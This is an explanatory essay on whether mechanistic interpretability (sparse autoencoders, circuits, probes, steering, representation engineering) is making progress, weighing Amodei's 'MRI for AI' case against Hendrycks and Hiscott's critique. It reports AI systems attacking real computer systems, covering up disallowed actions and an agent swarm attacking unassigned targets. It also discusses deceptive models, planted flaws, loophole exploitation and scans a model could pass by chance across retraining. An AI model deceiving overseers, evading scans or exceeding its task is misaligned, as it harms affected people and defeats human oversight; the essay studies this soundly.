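# Evidence of progress in mechanistic interpretability: where proponents and sceptics disagree

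## What mechanistic interpretability is, and four things "progress" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of them. Most tests of these models score their answers to questions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of the network produced an answer and how.

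They have to work this out because nobody wrote it down. Engineers choose the layout of the function, the training text and an objective, usually predicting the next fragment of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights in a great many small steps to improve the predictions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how models learn "but not what they learn". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares the process to growing a plant, where water, sunlight and a trellis direct the growth without fixing the exact shape. In ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app, a tip button is there because a programmer added it, but an engineer can read every number in a trained network and still not know what any of them is for.

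Researchers were looking inside small networks in the 1980s. The present field took shape around image models in the years up to 2020, when Chris Olah and his collaborators argued that networks consist of meaningful units joined by understandable algorithms. One of their units responded to cars by combining signals from other units, which responded to wheels low in the picture. Olah and Amodei then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where they had difficulty applying the same approach to language models.

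### The working vocabulary

When a language model reads a text, each layer turns each fragment of the text into a list of numbers, called *activations*. These change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each position in the list is called a neuron. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, as the car detector seemed to. Some neurons in language models do, but Amodei reports that the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

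So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that they take to represent a concept. A direction might have positive weights on neurons 12 and 840 and a small negative weight on neuron 2,001. To measure how strongly the feature is present in a text, researchers project the activations onto that direction. Anthropic's team found a feature for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". Barez and colleagues define the word more strictly, so that a feature must also have a causal effect on behaviour that involves the concept. Researchers label many published features before anyone has tested for that effect.

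The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three concepts (cats, invoices and rain). If the two neurons are the axes of a graph, each concept can be an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. A text about cats alone produces activations along the cat arrow. Reading along that arrow gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard by treating negative readings as zero. If cats and invoices appear together, each reads only 0.5. The scheme works as long as concepts seldom appear together, but it requires each neuron to help store at least two of them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, since neurons can also mix concepts when there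 is room for all of them.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes a list of activations *h*, converts it into a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from those few. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of the active features, and λ is a number that the researchers choose. No value of λ is correct, because raising it makes the features easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate. With a high λ, a sentence about a late shipment might have three active features, say delay, cargo and apology, which miss much of what the activations held. With a low λ it might have three hundred, which rebuild the activations closely but are too many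 for a reader to take in. The penalty also shrinks the strength of features that are present, so some later designs drop it and keep only the *k* strongest, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. With SAEs, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

Features describe what a model represents. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that researchers claim carry out a particular behaviour. In the standard example, a model continues a repeated sequence, predicting C after A B C A B. Researchers traced this behaviour in a small two-layer model to two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. One head copies each item's identity to the position after it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the latest B, the other head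 finds the position with that mark and raises the probability of C.

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time. *Attribution graphs* speed this up. Researchers replace part of the model with a simplified stand-in made of readable features, run one prompt, and draw which features influenced which. Amodei gives an example of the kind of chain this tracing shows. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Each graph covers only one prompt and inherits the stand-in's errors. It also doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to, because the method holds those choices fixed.

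Researchers also use three simpler tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a user's request is harmful. A *steering vector* is a direction added to or subtracted from the activations to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic did something similar when it amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. *Ablation* means removing a component, or replacing its value with an average, to see what depends on it. In small models, ablating the heads that continue repeated sequences damages the models' ability to pick up patterns from the text they are given.

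### Description, faithfulness, usefulness, assurance

Researchers report all of this as progress, but the word covers claims of very different strength.

*Description* is the claim that a structure exists in the network, such as a feature that is active on legal text or a probe that can read off whether a noun is singular or plural. Such results are plentiful, but they can easily mislead. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of an image model that recognises dog heads. Just before the layer that detects the head, the model has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very well. A probe on that earlier layer will therefore find a "dog head detector" that the model has not yet built.

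*Faithfulness* is the claim that the model really uses the structure as described. Researchers test this with interventions, ablating the part to see whether the behaviour fails and disabling everything else to see whether it survives. Barez and colleagues measure the first with a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of performance without the part to performance with it, and they advise comparing the result with the ablation of random parts of the same size. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour. One reason circuits don't explain more is that networks often have several routes to the same output, so removing a part that matters may change little. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in its account of reverse-engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts,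 describe what each part does and then validate the description.

Good reconstruction by an SAE is not the same as faithfulness either. In a test on artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that most of the SAE designs it tried missed over 90 per cent of the features while still reconstructing the data fairly well.

*Usefulness* means that a method does some job better than methods that take less effort or compute. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, require that the job can be described "without making any reference to interpretability". Detecting harmful requests meets this condition, but finding cleaner features does not. A method can be useful without being faithful, as when a probe reliably catches harmful requests by reading a direction the model never uses. A perfectly faithful account of how a model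 continues repeated letters may also have no practical use.

*Assurance* is evidence that a problem is absent. Testing a model from outside can reveal bad behaviour, but it can never show that no untried input would bring it out. Olah says he wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie". He notes that machine learning normally deals in average performance over a range of inputs, whereas this claim is about the worst case over all of them. He hopes that a complete set of features would give researchers something finite to check one by one, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. The set would need to be complete because a missing feature could be the one that matters.

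### A model that favours one supplier

Suppose a company uses a language model to read bids and recommend a supplier, and the model has picked up a preference for one bidder, Q. Its written reasons mention price, delivery and quality, and never the preference. When Q and a rival make identical offers, the model recommends Q 70 times in 100, where a fair model would do so 50 times. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

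A descriptive result might be an SAE feature that is active whenever a bid comes from Q, including bids that describe Q's products without naming the firm. This is a real finding, but any model that reads bids competently needs some way to track who is bidding, so the same feature would probably turn up in a fair model.

To show faithfulness, the researcher ablates the feature and reruns the same offers. Q's share falls from 70 to 55 per cent. Ablating randomly chosen features of similar strength leaves it at 70, and turning the Q feature up raises it to 90. The model still adds up invoices correctly, so the ablation has not broken it more generally. The researcher can now claim that the model uses this feature when it favours Q, and that the feature accounts for 15 of the 20 excess points. The other 5 come from parts of the model that nobody has identified.

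Whether any of this is useful depends on how well other methods do the same job. Suppose an auditor has to pick out the five biased models from a batch of fifty. The simple method is to swap the names on identical bids and count how often the model picks each name. Over 1,000 bids, chance typically moves a fair model's share by about 1.6 points either way, so a share of 70 per cent is clear evidence of bias, and an auditor can find it within hours without access to the model's internals. When the bias is this visible, the SAE can at best match the name swap. It could do better if the preference appeared only on contracts above a certain value, or only when nothing in the prompt suggested a test, since the name swap would miss it unless the auditor happened to try the right conditions. Convincing evidence that the SAE is useful would be that it finds all five biased models when the name swap,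 with the same resources, finds three.

The company retrains the model and wants to know whether it favours any firm. The absence of the old Q feature does not settle this, because the preference may survive in the parts that carried the other 5 points, or the model may have come to favour another firm. A complete account of how the model ranks bids would settle it. Without one, the company can measure how often the auditing method succeeds on models with a known flaw. If auditors plant a preference in 100 models, and the method catches 95 of them and raises a false alarm on 5 of 100 clean models, then a manager who started with a 10 per cent suspicion should lower it to about 0.6 per cent after a clean result (0.005 divided by 0.86). That is useful, but it does not show that the model never favours a firm. The estimate also assumes that the planted preferences resemble those that training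 produces by accident, which nobody can check directly.

### The dispute in dates

Disagreement over which of these kinds of evidence the field has, and which it needs, became public in 2025.

- **March 2025:** Smith and colleagues announce that Google DeepMind's team is giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.
- **April 2025:** Amodei bets on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.
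- **May 2025:** Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott call for fewer resources for the field, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).
- **December 2025:** Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sets out the DeepMind team's turn to concrete safety problems, and Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.
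- **2026:** Barez and colleagues call for common standards of evidence, so that researchers can compare one method's claims with another's.

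## The case for an "MRI for AI"

Amodei argues that developers who can't see why a model behaves as it does can't predict when it will act in ways nobody intended. They also struggle to prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse requests such as help with biological weapons, but users find jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering anyway), and developers learn that a jailbreak exists only when somebody finds it by trial. Amodei thinks that developers who could look inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model holds. He also gives less dramatic examples of the problems opacity causes, such as lenders being unable to use these models to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions.

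Amodei worries most about deception. Anthropic and others can question a model and watch what it does, but a model inclined to deceive people would deceive its testers too. Amodei compares this to asking a man whether he is a terrorist, since the answer may reveal something but nobody would rely on it. The opacity of models also makes it hard to settle the argument about how real the danger is. By April 2025 researchers had made models lie by training them in somewhat artificial ways, and had seen models do something like cheating on tests. Amodei knew of no model that had developed a general intent to deceive people to gain power in more natural conditions. Some people found the theoretical case for that danger compelling and others found it laughable, and he sympathised with both. He expected that any "smoking gun" would most likely come from interpretability.

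All of this assumes that a model which can disguise its answers can't disguise its activations equally well. Amodei argues that developers reward models for answers that look good, so a model may learn to give such answers without being good. As long as nobody rewards it for activations that look good, a scan of the activations remains an independent check. He therefore warns developers against training production models on interpretability results, and against consulting the scan too often during one training run. The second warning matters because repeated scans give a deceptive model more chances to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan misses a deceptive model one time in ten, and the developer retrains whenever the scan detects deception. If retraining never removes the deception and the scans' errors are independent, the model has a 10 per cent chance of passing the first scan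 and an 88 per cent chance of passing within twenty.

Amodei also argued that the work was urgent. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they work. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, though not an all-or-nothing one, since each advance in interpretability lets researchers diagnose a little more. To speed up interpretability, he asked for more researchers and for laws that make companies disclose their safety practices. He did not want laws mandating scans, because nobody could yet say what such laws should require. He also asked for export controls on chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years and let them use part of it to get interpretability ready.

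### A bet and a goal

Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will be "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", which he calls a true "MRI for AI". He has in mind a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, treat what they found and scan again, as a doctor does with a patient. Anthropic itself aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

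Press coverage blurred the difference between detecting problems in models and fully explaining how models work. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported the target correctly in its text, but its headline suggests that Anthropic had promised a full explanation. Detection requires much less, just as a thermometer detects most fevers without showing what causes them. A target is also a weaker commitment than a forecast, because a company may set a target it doubts it will reach.

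Both claims are hard to score. Amodei doesn't say which problems count towards "most". If a model had thirty-five trivial faults, such as apologising too much, and five dangerous ones, a method that found thirty of the trivial faults and none of the dangerous ones would have detected most of its problems. He also gives no figure for the share of faults a method must catch, or the false alarms it may raise on sound models, to detect problems "reliably". "By 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by its end, which is 20 or 32 months after the essay. The bet is also vague, because "very advanced AI" could mean the best models of 2025 or the best models of the year in which somebody checks.

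The dates also fit together badly. Amodei's 5 to 10 years, read as a range, runs from April 2030 to April 2035. If the country of geniuses arrived in 2027 and export controls gained two years, the time would run out in 2029, before the range begins. Powerful AI could arrive later, since his "as soon as" gives only the earliest date, and the scan could come sooner than he bet. Still, only the 2027 goal falls early enough to help with the arrival he feared, so its vagueness matters more than the bet's.

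### The results he counts

Amodei bases his optimism on Anthropic's own results. The best known is the catalogue of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic labelled with the help of an AI system. The catalogue is descriptive and covers about 3 per cent of the billion concepts that Amodei says a small model could hold, or less if a mid-sized model like Sonnet holds more. Nobody has counted the total, so researchers can't tell from a longer catalogue how far they have to go. Outsiders have also become less impressed by such catalogues. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

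Amplifying a feature, as Anthropic did with its Golden Gate Bridge feature, provides some evidence of faithfulness because it shows that the feature can drive behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its normal strength, when the model mentions the bridge only where relevant.

As evidence, the traced circuits fall between description and faithfulness. Amodei's examples include the chain from Dallas to Austin, a model that plans rhymes ahead when it writes poetry, and one that shares concepts across languages. A traced diagram is evidence of faithfulness only if changing the real model has the effect the diagram predicts. Anthropic had found only a few circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

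The exercise with a planted flaw comes closest to showing that interpretability is useful. One team gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. Amodei doesn't compare them with teams that worked without the tools, so his account doesn't show whether the tools were why they succeeded.

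None of these results provides the assurance needed to trust a clean scan. Amodei concedes much of this. He imagines researchers knowing all of a model's concepts and circuits and asks, "So what?" He says a gap remains between abstract theory and practical value, and he presents the planted-flaw exercise as a start on closing it. In the year to April 2025, researchers became able to identify millions of concepts and trace a model's steps. This is fast progress in description, with some in faithfulness, and Amodei is extrapolating when he infers that reliable diagnosis will follow.

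### Why interpretability might catch up

If interpretability is losing the race, that is a reason to invest in it only if the field can speed up. In 2023, Olah gave some reasons to hope that it can. Features often come in families, so researchers may not need to study them one at a time. In some language models, for example, he and his colleagues saw neurons that each seemed to stand for a particular word fragment in a particular language. With 1,000 fragments and 50 languages, there would be 50,000 separate features, but a researcher could understand them all as one rule with two variables, the fragment and the language. Different networks also seem to learn many of the same features, at least in image models, so work on one model may carry over to the next.

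Olah also hoped that AI systems would do the analysis, in which case interpretability would speed up as the models improved. This is probably the most direct answer to the race, but he saw a drawback. Researchers who rely on AI to audit AI have to trust the auditor, and the ways around that problem may make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. It would then lose some of the independence that Amodei values in it. Olah described the whole programme as a north star with "a significant chance of not working".

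Eric Ho makes a more confident case in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), published by Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools. Ho notes that biologists have learned much about living things from imperfect and indirect measurements, whereas AI researchers can read every number in a network and rerun any experiment as often as they like. He also thinks that models have a simpler internal structure than their size suggests. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and other researchers found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Ho puts the field at fewer than 150 full-time researchers, so it has had little chance to show what it could do at scale.

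The point about access is strong, since a neuroscientist can't rerun a brain. But researchers can read every number in a language model and still misinterpret them, and for most concepts they have no known answer to check against. Ho's genome example avoids this problem because biologists had worked out the tree of life independently. He recommends scientific models as a testing ground for that reason.

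Ho's main example of why such tools are needed is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before release that something was "off". Ho suggests that better tools might have let them trace that impression to a cause, but this is a conjecture about tools that did not exist. He writes that success "is not guaranteed" and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain. He is also not independent, since his company's business depends on the answer and he thanks Olah for comments on a draft.

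### What became of the 2027 goal

Amodei continued to describe the work as a success. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of excerpts from his January 2026 essay, includes his judgement that Anthropic had "made a great deal of progress" in looking inside Claude. In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic promised that by 1 October its assessments of Claude's behaviour would draw on interpretability findings, and that it would check its methods on intentionally misaligned models. This formal commitment was more modest than the 2027 goal, because the company could meet it without detecting any particular share of problems.

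In October Anthropic retired the promise "in its current form". It reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes on each model's testing, contained interpretability evidence. It had also used misaligned models to attack its own safety arguments, though less extensively than intended. Its remaining alignment commitment is to keep updating its public Constitution, which states how it wants Claude to behave. Neither version of the roadmap contains the 2027 wording, so Anthropic has not renewed or withdrawn the goal there, and outsiders have no published test of whether the company met it.

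The research also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's team had historically aimed at "fully understanding" the mechanisms of networks, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. Lindsey's reasons partly support Amodei's premises, because outward evidence is getting weaker, as Amodei feared. Testers can learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

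The shift is compatible with the goal of an "MRI for AI", which never required a complete account of a model. Catching misbehaviour during training and deployment, one of the aims Lindsey lists, is if anything closer to the 2027 goal than the old programme was. But much of the other work he describes investigates misbehaviour after it has happened. His team helps to establish why Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Doctors use MRI to find a disease before it kills the patient, and even a good explanation after the event can't do that.

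Amodei had meanwhile changed his mind about the race. In 2025 he doubted that companies would slow down for safety, and compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with his toe. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" "a real reversal". She traces the change to AI systems' growing part in building their successors, and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. Amodei had earlier hoped to speed up interpretability enough to keep up with the models, and by the time of the essay he also wanted to slow the models down.

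### What would count against it

The 2027 goal is the easier of the two claims to test. At the end of 2027, the latest date the deadline allows, somebody could list the serious problems found in released models and check how many an interpretability scan had flagged before release. If people had found most of them through the models' behaviour, Anthropic would have missed its goal on any ordinary reading of "most". The incidents that Lindsey mentions would be on that list, and they already count somewhat against Amodei's expectation that the smoking gun would come from inside a model, since the alarming evidence of 2026 included things that models did. He could reply that behaviour doesn't reveal intent, and that only a look inside can distinguish a model that seeks power from one that recklessly pursues a test score.

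The longer bet can't fail until April 2035, but evidence could weaken it sooner. Amodei says that every advance in interpretability increases the ability to diagnose models. If the catalogues of features and circuits kept growing while the share of planted faults that auditors catch stayed flat, or fell with each larger model, his assumption that better description leads to better diagnosis would look wrong. A developer could also spoil the scan without noticing, by training against it or by retraining until a model passed. Models would then keep passing, but by Amodei's own reasoning the results would mean very little.

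Someone other than the developer would need to do the scoring. Ball quotes Amodei as admitting of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Some outside checking began in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them is Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. Goodfire's independence is open to question because The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with the start-up about a possible acquisition or partnership.

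## The case that the search for mechanisms is misguided

In his essay, Amodei extrapolated from a year of fast progress. A month later, in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew the opposite conclusion from roughly fifteen years of work. They argued that the field misjudges what kind of thing a neural network is, and that its methods have disappointed one after another. They would let some exploration continue with fewer resources, but they advise anyone planning for AI safety to "assume it will not work out". Hendrycks has a stake in the question because he helped to develop the approach they recommend instead.

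### Models as complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott think neural networks are more like the weather than like clockwork, which an engineer can take apart and understand piece by piece. These networks are complex systems, in which many parts interact through countless weak connections and the whole behaves in ways that no part does alone. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't trace molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could spell out a modern model's reasoning step by step. People can't even explain many of their own choices. For example, a driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces responds to more factors than he could list.

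This is a good argument against explaining a model one multiplication at a time, but few researchers try to do that. Features and circuits are already higher-level descriptions. Scientists also study complex systems at several levels at once, as biologists do with genes and animal behaviour. The best level for a given question is the one that lets researchers predict what the system will do, and they can only find it by trying different ones.

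### A billion to one

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation a person could hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be roughly a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

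The ratio applies only to an explanation of everything the model does. In the invented case of the company choosing a supplier, one sentence (the model uses a feature for firm Q when it ranks bids) accounted for 15 of the 20 points of bias. Nobody could rebuild the model from that sentence, but explaining the bias doesn't require rebuilding it. Hinton's remark has the same limit. No short rule recognises every pedestrian, but there may be a short, true explanation of why a network missed a particular one, for instance that it relied on seeing legs and a pram hid the legs.

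However, even short explanations become unmanageable in large numbers. At one kilobyte each, descriptions of the billion concepts in Amodei's estimate would fill a terabyte, and a person who read one every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 317 years. A complete account of a model that is short enough to grasp therefore looks very unlikely. Olah hoped instead for a finite set that researchers could check item by item, and software could do much of the checking. The compression argument shows that this would be a huge job but does not rule it out.

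The argument is strongest on edge cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a summary keeps the main patterns and drops the unusual situations, which is often where the danger lies. If a model handles 10 million requests a day and an explanation correctly predicts what it does with 99.9 per cent of them, the explanation still gets 10,000 a day wrong, and every dangerous response could be among them. Researchers can still explain a strange case, since an attribution graph covers a single prompt, however odd, but they may learn which prompt to look at only when something goes wrong.

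Researchers in the field have seen versions of this problem themselves. According to *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), common ways of simplifying a network can mislead researchers about how it behaves on new inputs.

### The record

Hendrycks and Hiscott list five methods that generated excitement but, in their view, failed to last. They call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Four of the five rest on studies published between 2018 and 2023, on models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The findings in the original papers are more mixed than the article's summary of them.

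In feature visualisation, researchers generate a synthetic image that strongly activates one unit in an image model, hoping to see what the unit responds to. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that the images are often strange and that many units respond to several unrelated things. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020), which they cite as an example, tested whether such images help people predict what will activate a unit. With the synthetic images, people were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the images did carry information. But the simpler method of showing people ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same units helped them more, and they answered faster and with more confidence.

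A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually an image, that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but could only guess on new ones, so maps of what they had learned should have differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

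Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed when the weights were randomised. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Gradients and GradCAM passed. Some of the other methods produced maps that still looked right after the weights were randomised, although the signs of their scores had become meaningless. The article reports only the failure, as though it applied to saliency maps in general. That is only slightly too broad, since *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Saliency maps are also weak evidence about the search for mechanisms, because they highlight parts of the input and don't describe the parts of the network.

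Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to interpret single neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, by finding the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about dated historical events, and those from a collection of novels were about characters handling objects such as business cards and walkie-talkies. Across four such datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 different apparent meanings.

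The control was more damaging. Two annotators judged each group of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked it. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the groups for real neurons and 82 per cent of the groups for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of the groups of randomly chosen sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the network uses that direction.

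Bolukbasi and colleagues found some patterns in BERT that held across datasets, and they did not rule out that the model has meaningful directions. They divided each dataset into five equal bands by how strongly a neuron responded, and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Of the neuron-word pairs they tested, 1.9 per cent showed such a trend in all four datasets, where chance would produce almost none. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets, and this advice applies equally to anyone who labels a sparse autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate them most.

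*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. It focuses on how the model turns the right answer into the letter A, B, C or D, and sets aside how the model identifies that answer. Giving the correct letter can be hard for a model. A version with 7 billion weights scored 26 per cent when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the large one scored 68 per cent.

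The researchers measured how much each component pushed the output towards the correct letter. They then took the activations of the strongest components from a run on one question and inserted them into a run on another question with a different answer. A set of 45 of the model's roughly 5,200 components recovered almost all of its performance. The tools had previously worked on models such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which is about 600 times smaller. Some of the attention heads seemed to pick the correct letter by its place in the list, for example as the second item. That explanation worked on ordinary questions, but it only partly explained what the heads did when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

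In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as a sign that the methods might not scale. The paper supports the narrower claim that the methods for locating the important parts did scale, but the explanation of what those parts do failed on unusual inputs, which is the edge-case problem in a real model. The study also complicates the article's argument that single components reveal little because models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. On this task, fewer than 1 per cent of the components accounted for most of the model's performance.

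**Sparse autoencoders (SAEs).** The last item is the most recent. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Their article has two versions, which differ on what Google DeepMind did next. At the start of the newsletter version, AI Frontiers reports that the company was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". On the website, the same sentence refers to researchers deprioritising work on SAEs. The website is right, since Smith and colleagues' team continued to work on interpretability. Newsletter readers could easily mistake the team's doubts about SAEs for a judgement on the whole field.

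The record justifies considerable suspicion of any interpretation that merely looks convincing, but it gives less support to the claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Interpretability researchers and their close colleagues did much of the debunking themselves, and they dispute some of it. For instance, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed a later claim of an illusion, which concerned a method for finding the part of a model's activations that controls a behaviour. They argued that the critics' definition would classify even good explanations as illusions, though they credited the critics with pushing the field forward.

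### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. Their preferred method is representation engineering, or RepE. Typically, a researcher gives a model two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to answer honestly or dishonestly, and records its activations. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction for honesty.

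Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations average (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. The difference is (2, −1). To read the model, the researcher multiplies each new pair of activations by these numbers and adds the results, which gives 5 for the honest average and 0 for the dishonest one. An answer that scores 1 is probably dishonest. To control the model, the researcher adds (2, −1) to its activations, which turns the dishonest average into the honest one. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Hendrycks and his colleagues have used RepE to make models more honest, make them harder to attack and remove knowledge with dangerous uses.

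Whether RepE is a rival to mechanistic interpretability depends mostly on definitions. Hendrycks and Hiscott define mechanistic interpretability as the search for the specific neurons and circuits behind a task, which excludes RepE, but under the field's usual, broader definition RepE is a branch of it. Its honesty direction is a kind of probe when researchers read it and a steering vector when they add it to a model's activations. In *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of the article, the person who started the thread saw no reason why both approaches couldn't be useful. A reader of the AI Frontiers newsletter described an experiment on a small model in which groups of SAE features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is thin evidence, since it is one commenter's account of his own work, but it shows how SAEs can lead researchers to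 the kind of broad pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott want them to study.

With RepE, the researcher chooses a concept, such as honesty, and then finds a direction for it. An SAE produces a list of features that nobody specified in advance. Most are unimportant, but one might reveal a problem that nobody had thought of. RepE is therefore the more natural choice for a known risk, but it helps less with an unknown one.

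Some of the same criticism applies to RepE. The BERT illusion was as strong for directions that combine many neurons as for single neurons, and Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that researchers who use such directions without checking them on several datasets could cause unintended effects. A direction for honesty extracted from short factual questions might represent something else in a long negotiation. Researchers can find such a direction without knowing how the model computes it or when it will stop working.

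### An earlier sceptic

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, published a broader attack in 2023, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He admitted that he had erred on the side of overstating his claims. Much of his case doesn't depend on models being too complex to understand.

Segerie mainly objected to the hope of making a model safe by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones. He thought this would fail even with a good list, because a feature is not dangerous by itself. If a unit responds to pictures of guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might only be able to recognise guns, which a safe model also needs to do. The worrying properties are broad abilities such as hacking, or a model's awareness of its own situation. That awareness may draw on ordinary information such as the date and the user's needs, and removing that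 information would make the model worse at its job. This objection is more serious than the compression argument because a longer catalogue doesn't answer it. Researchers would have to show how features combine to produce a harmful action, which means tracing circuits.

He was no more hopeful about circuits. One analysis of a model with only two layers needed four rounds of refinement to recover 86 per cent of the model's performance on the measure used. He argued that translating GPT-4 completely into readable code would be beyond human ability, and dangerous if anyone achieved it, because others could use the code to build stronger systems.

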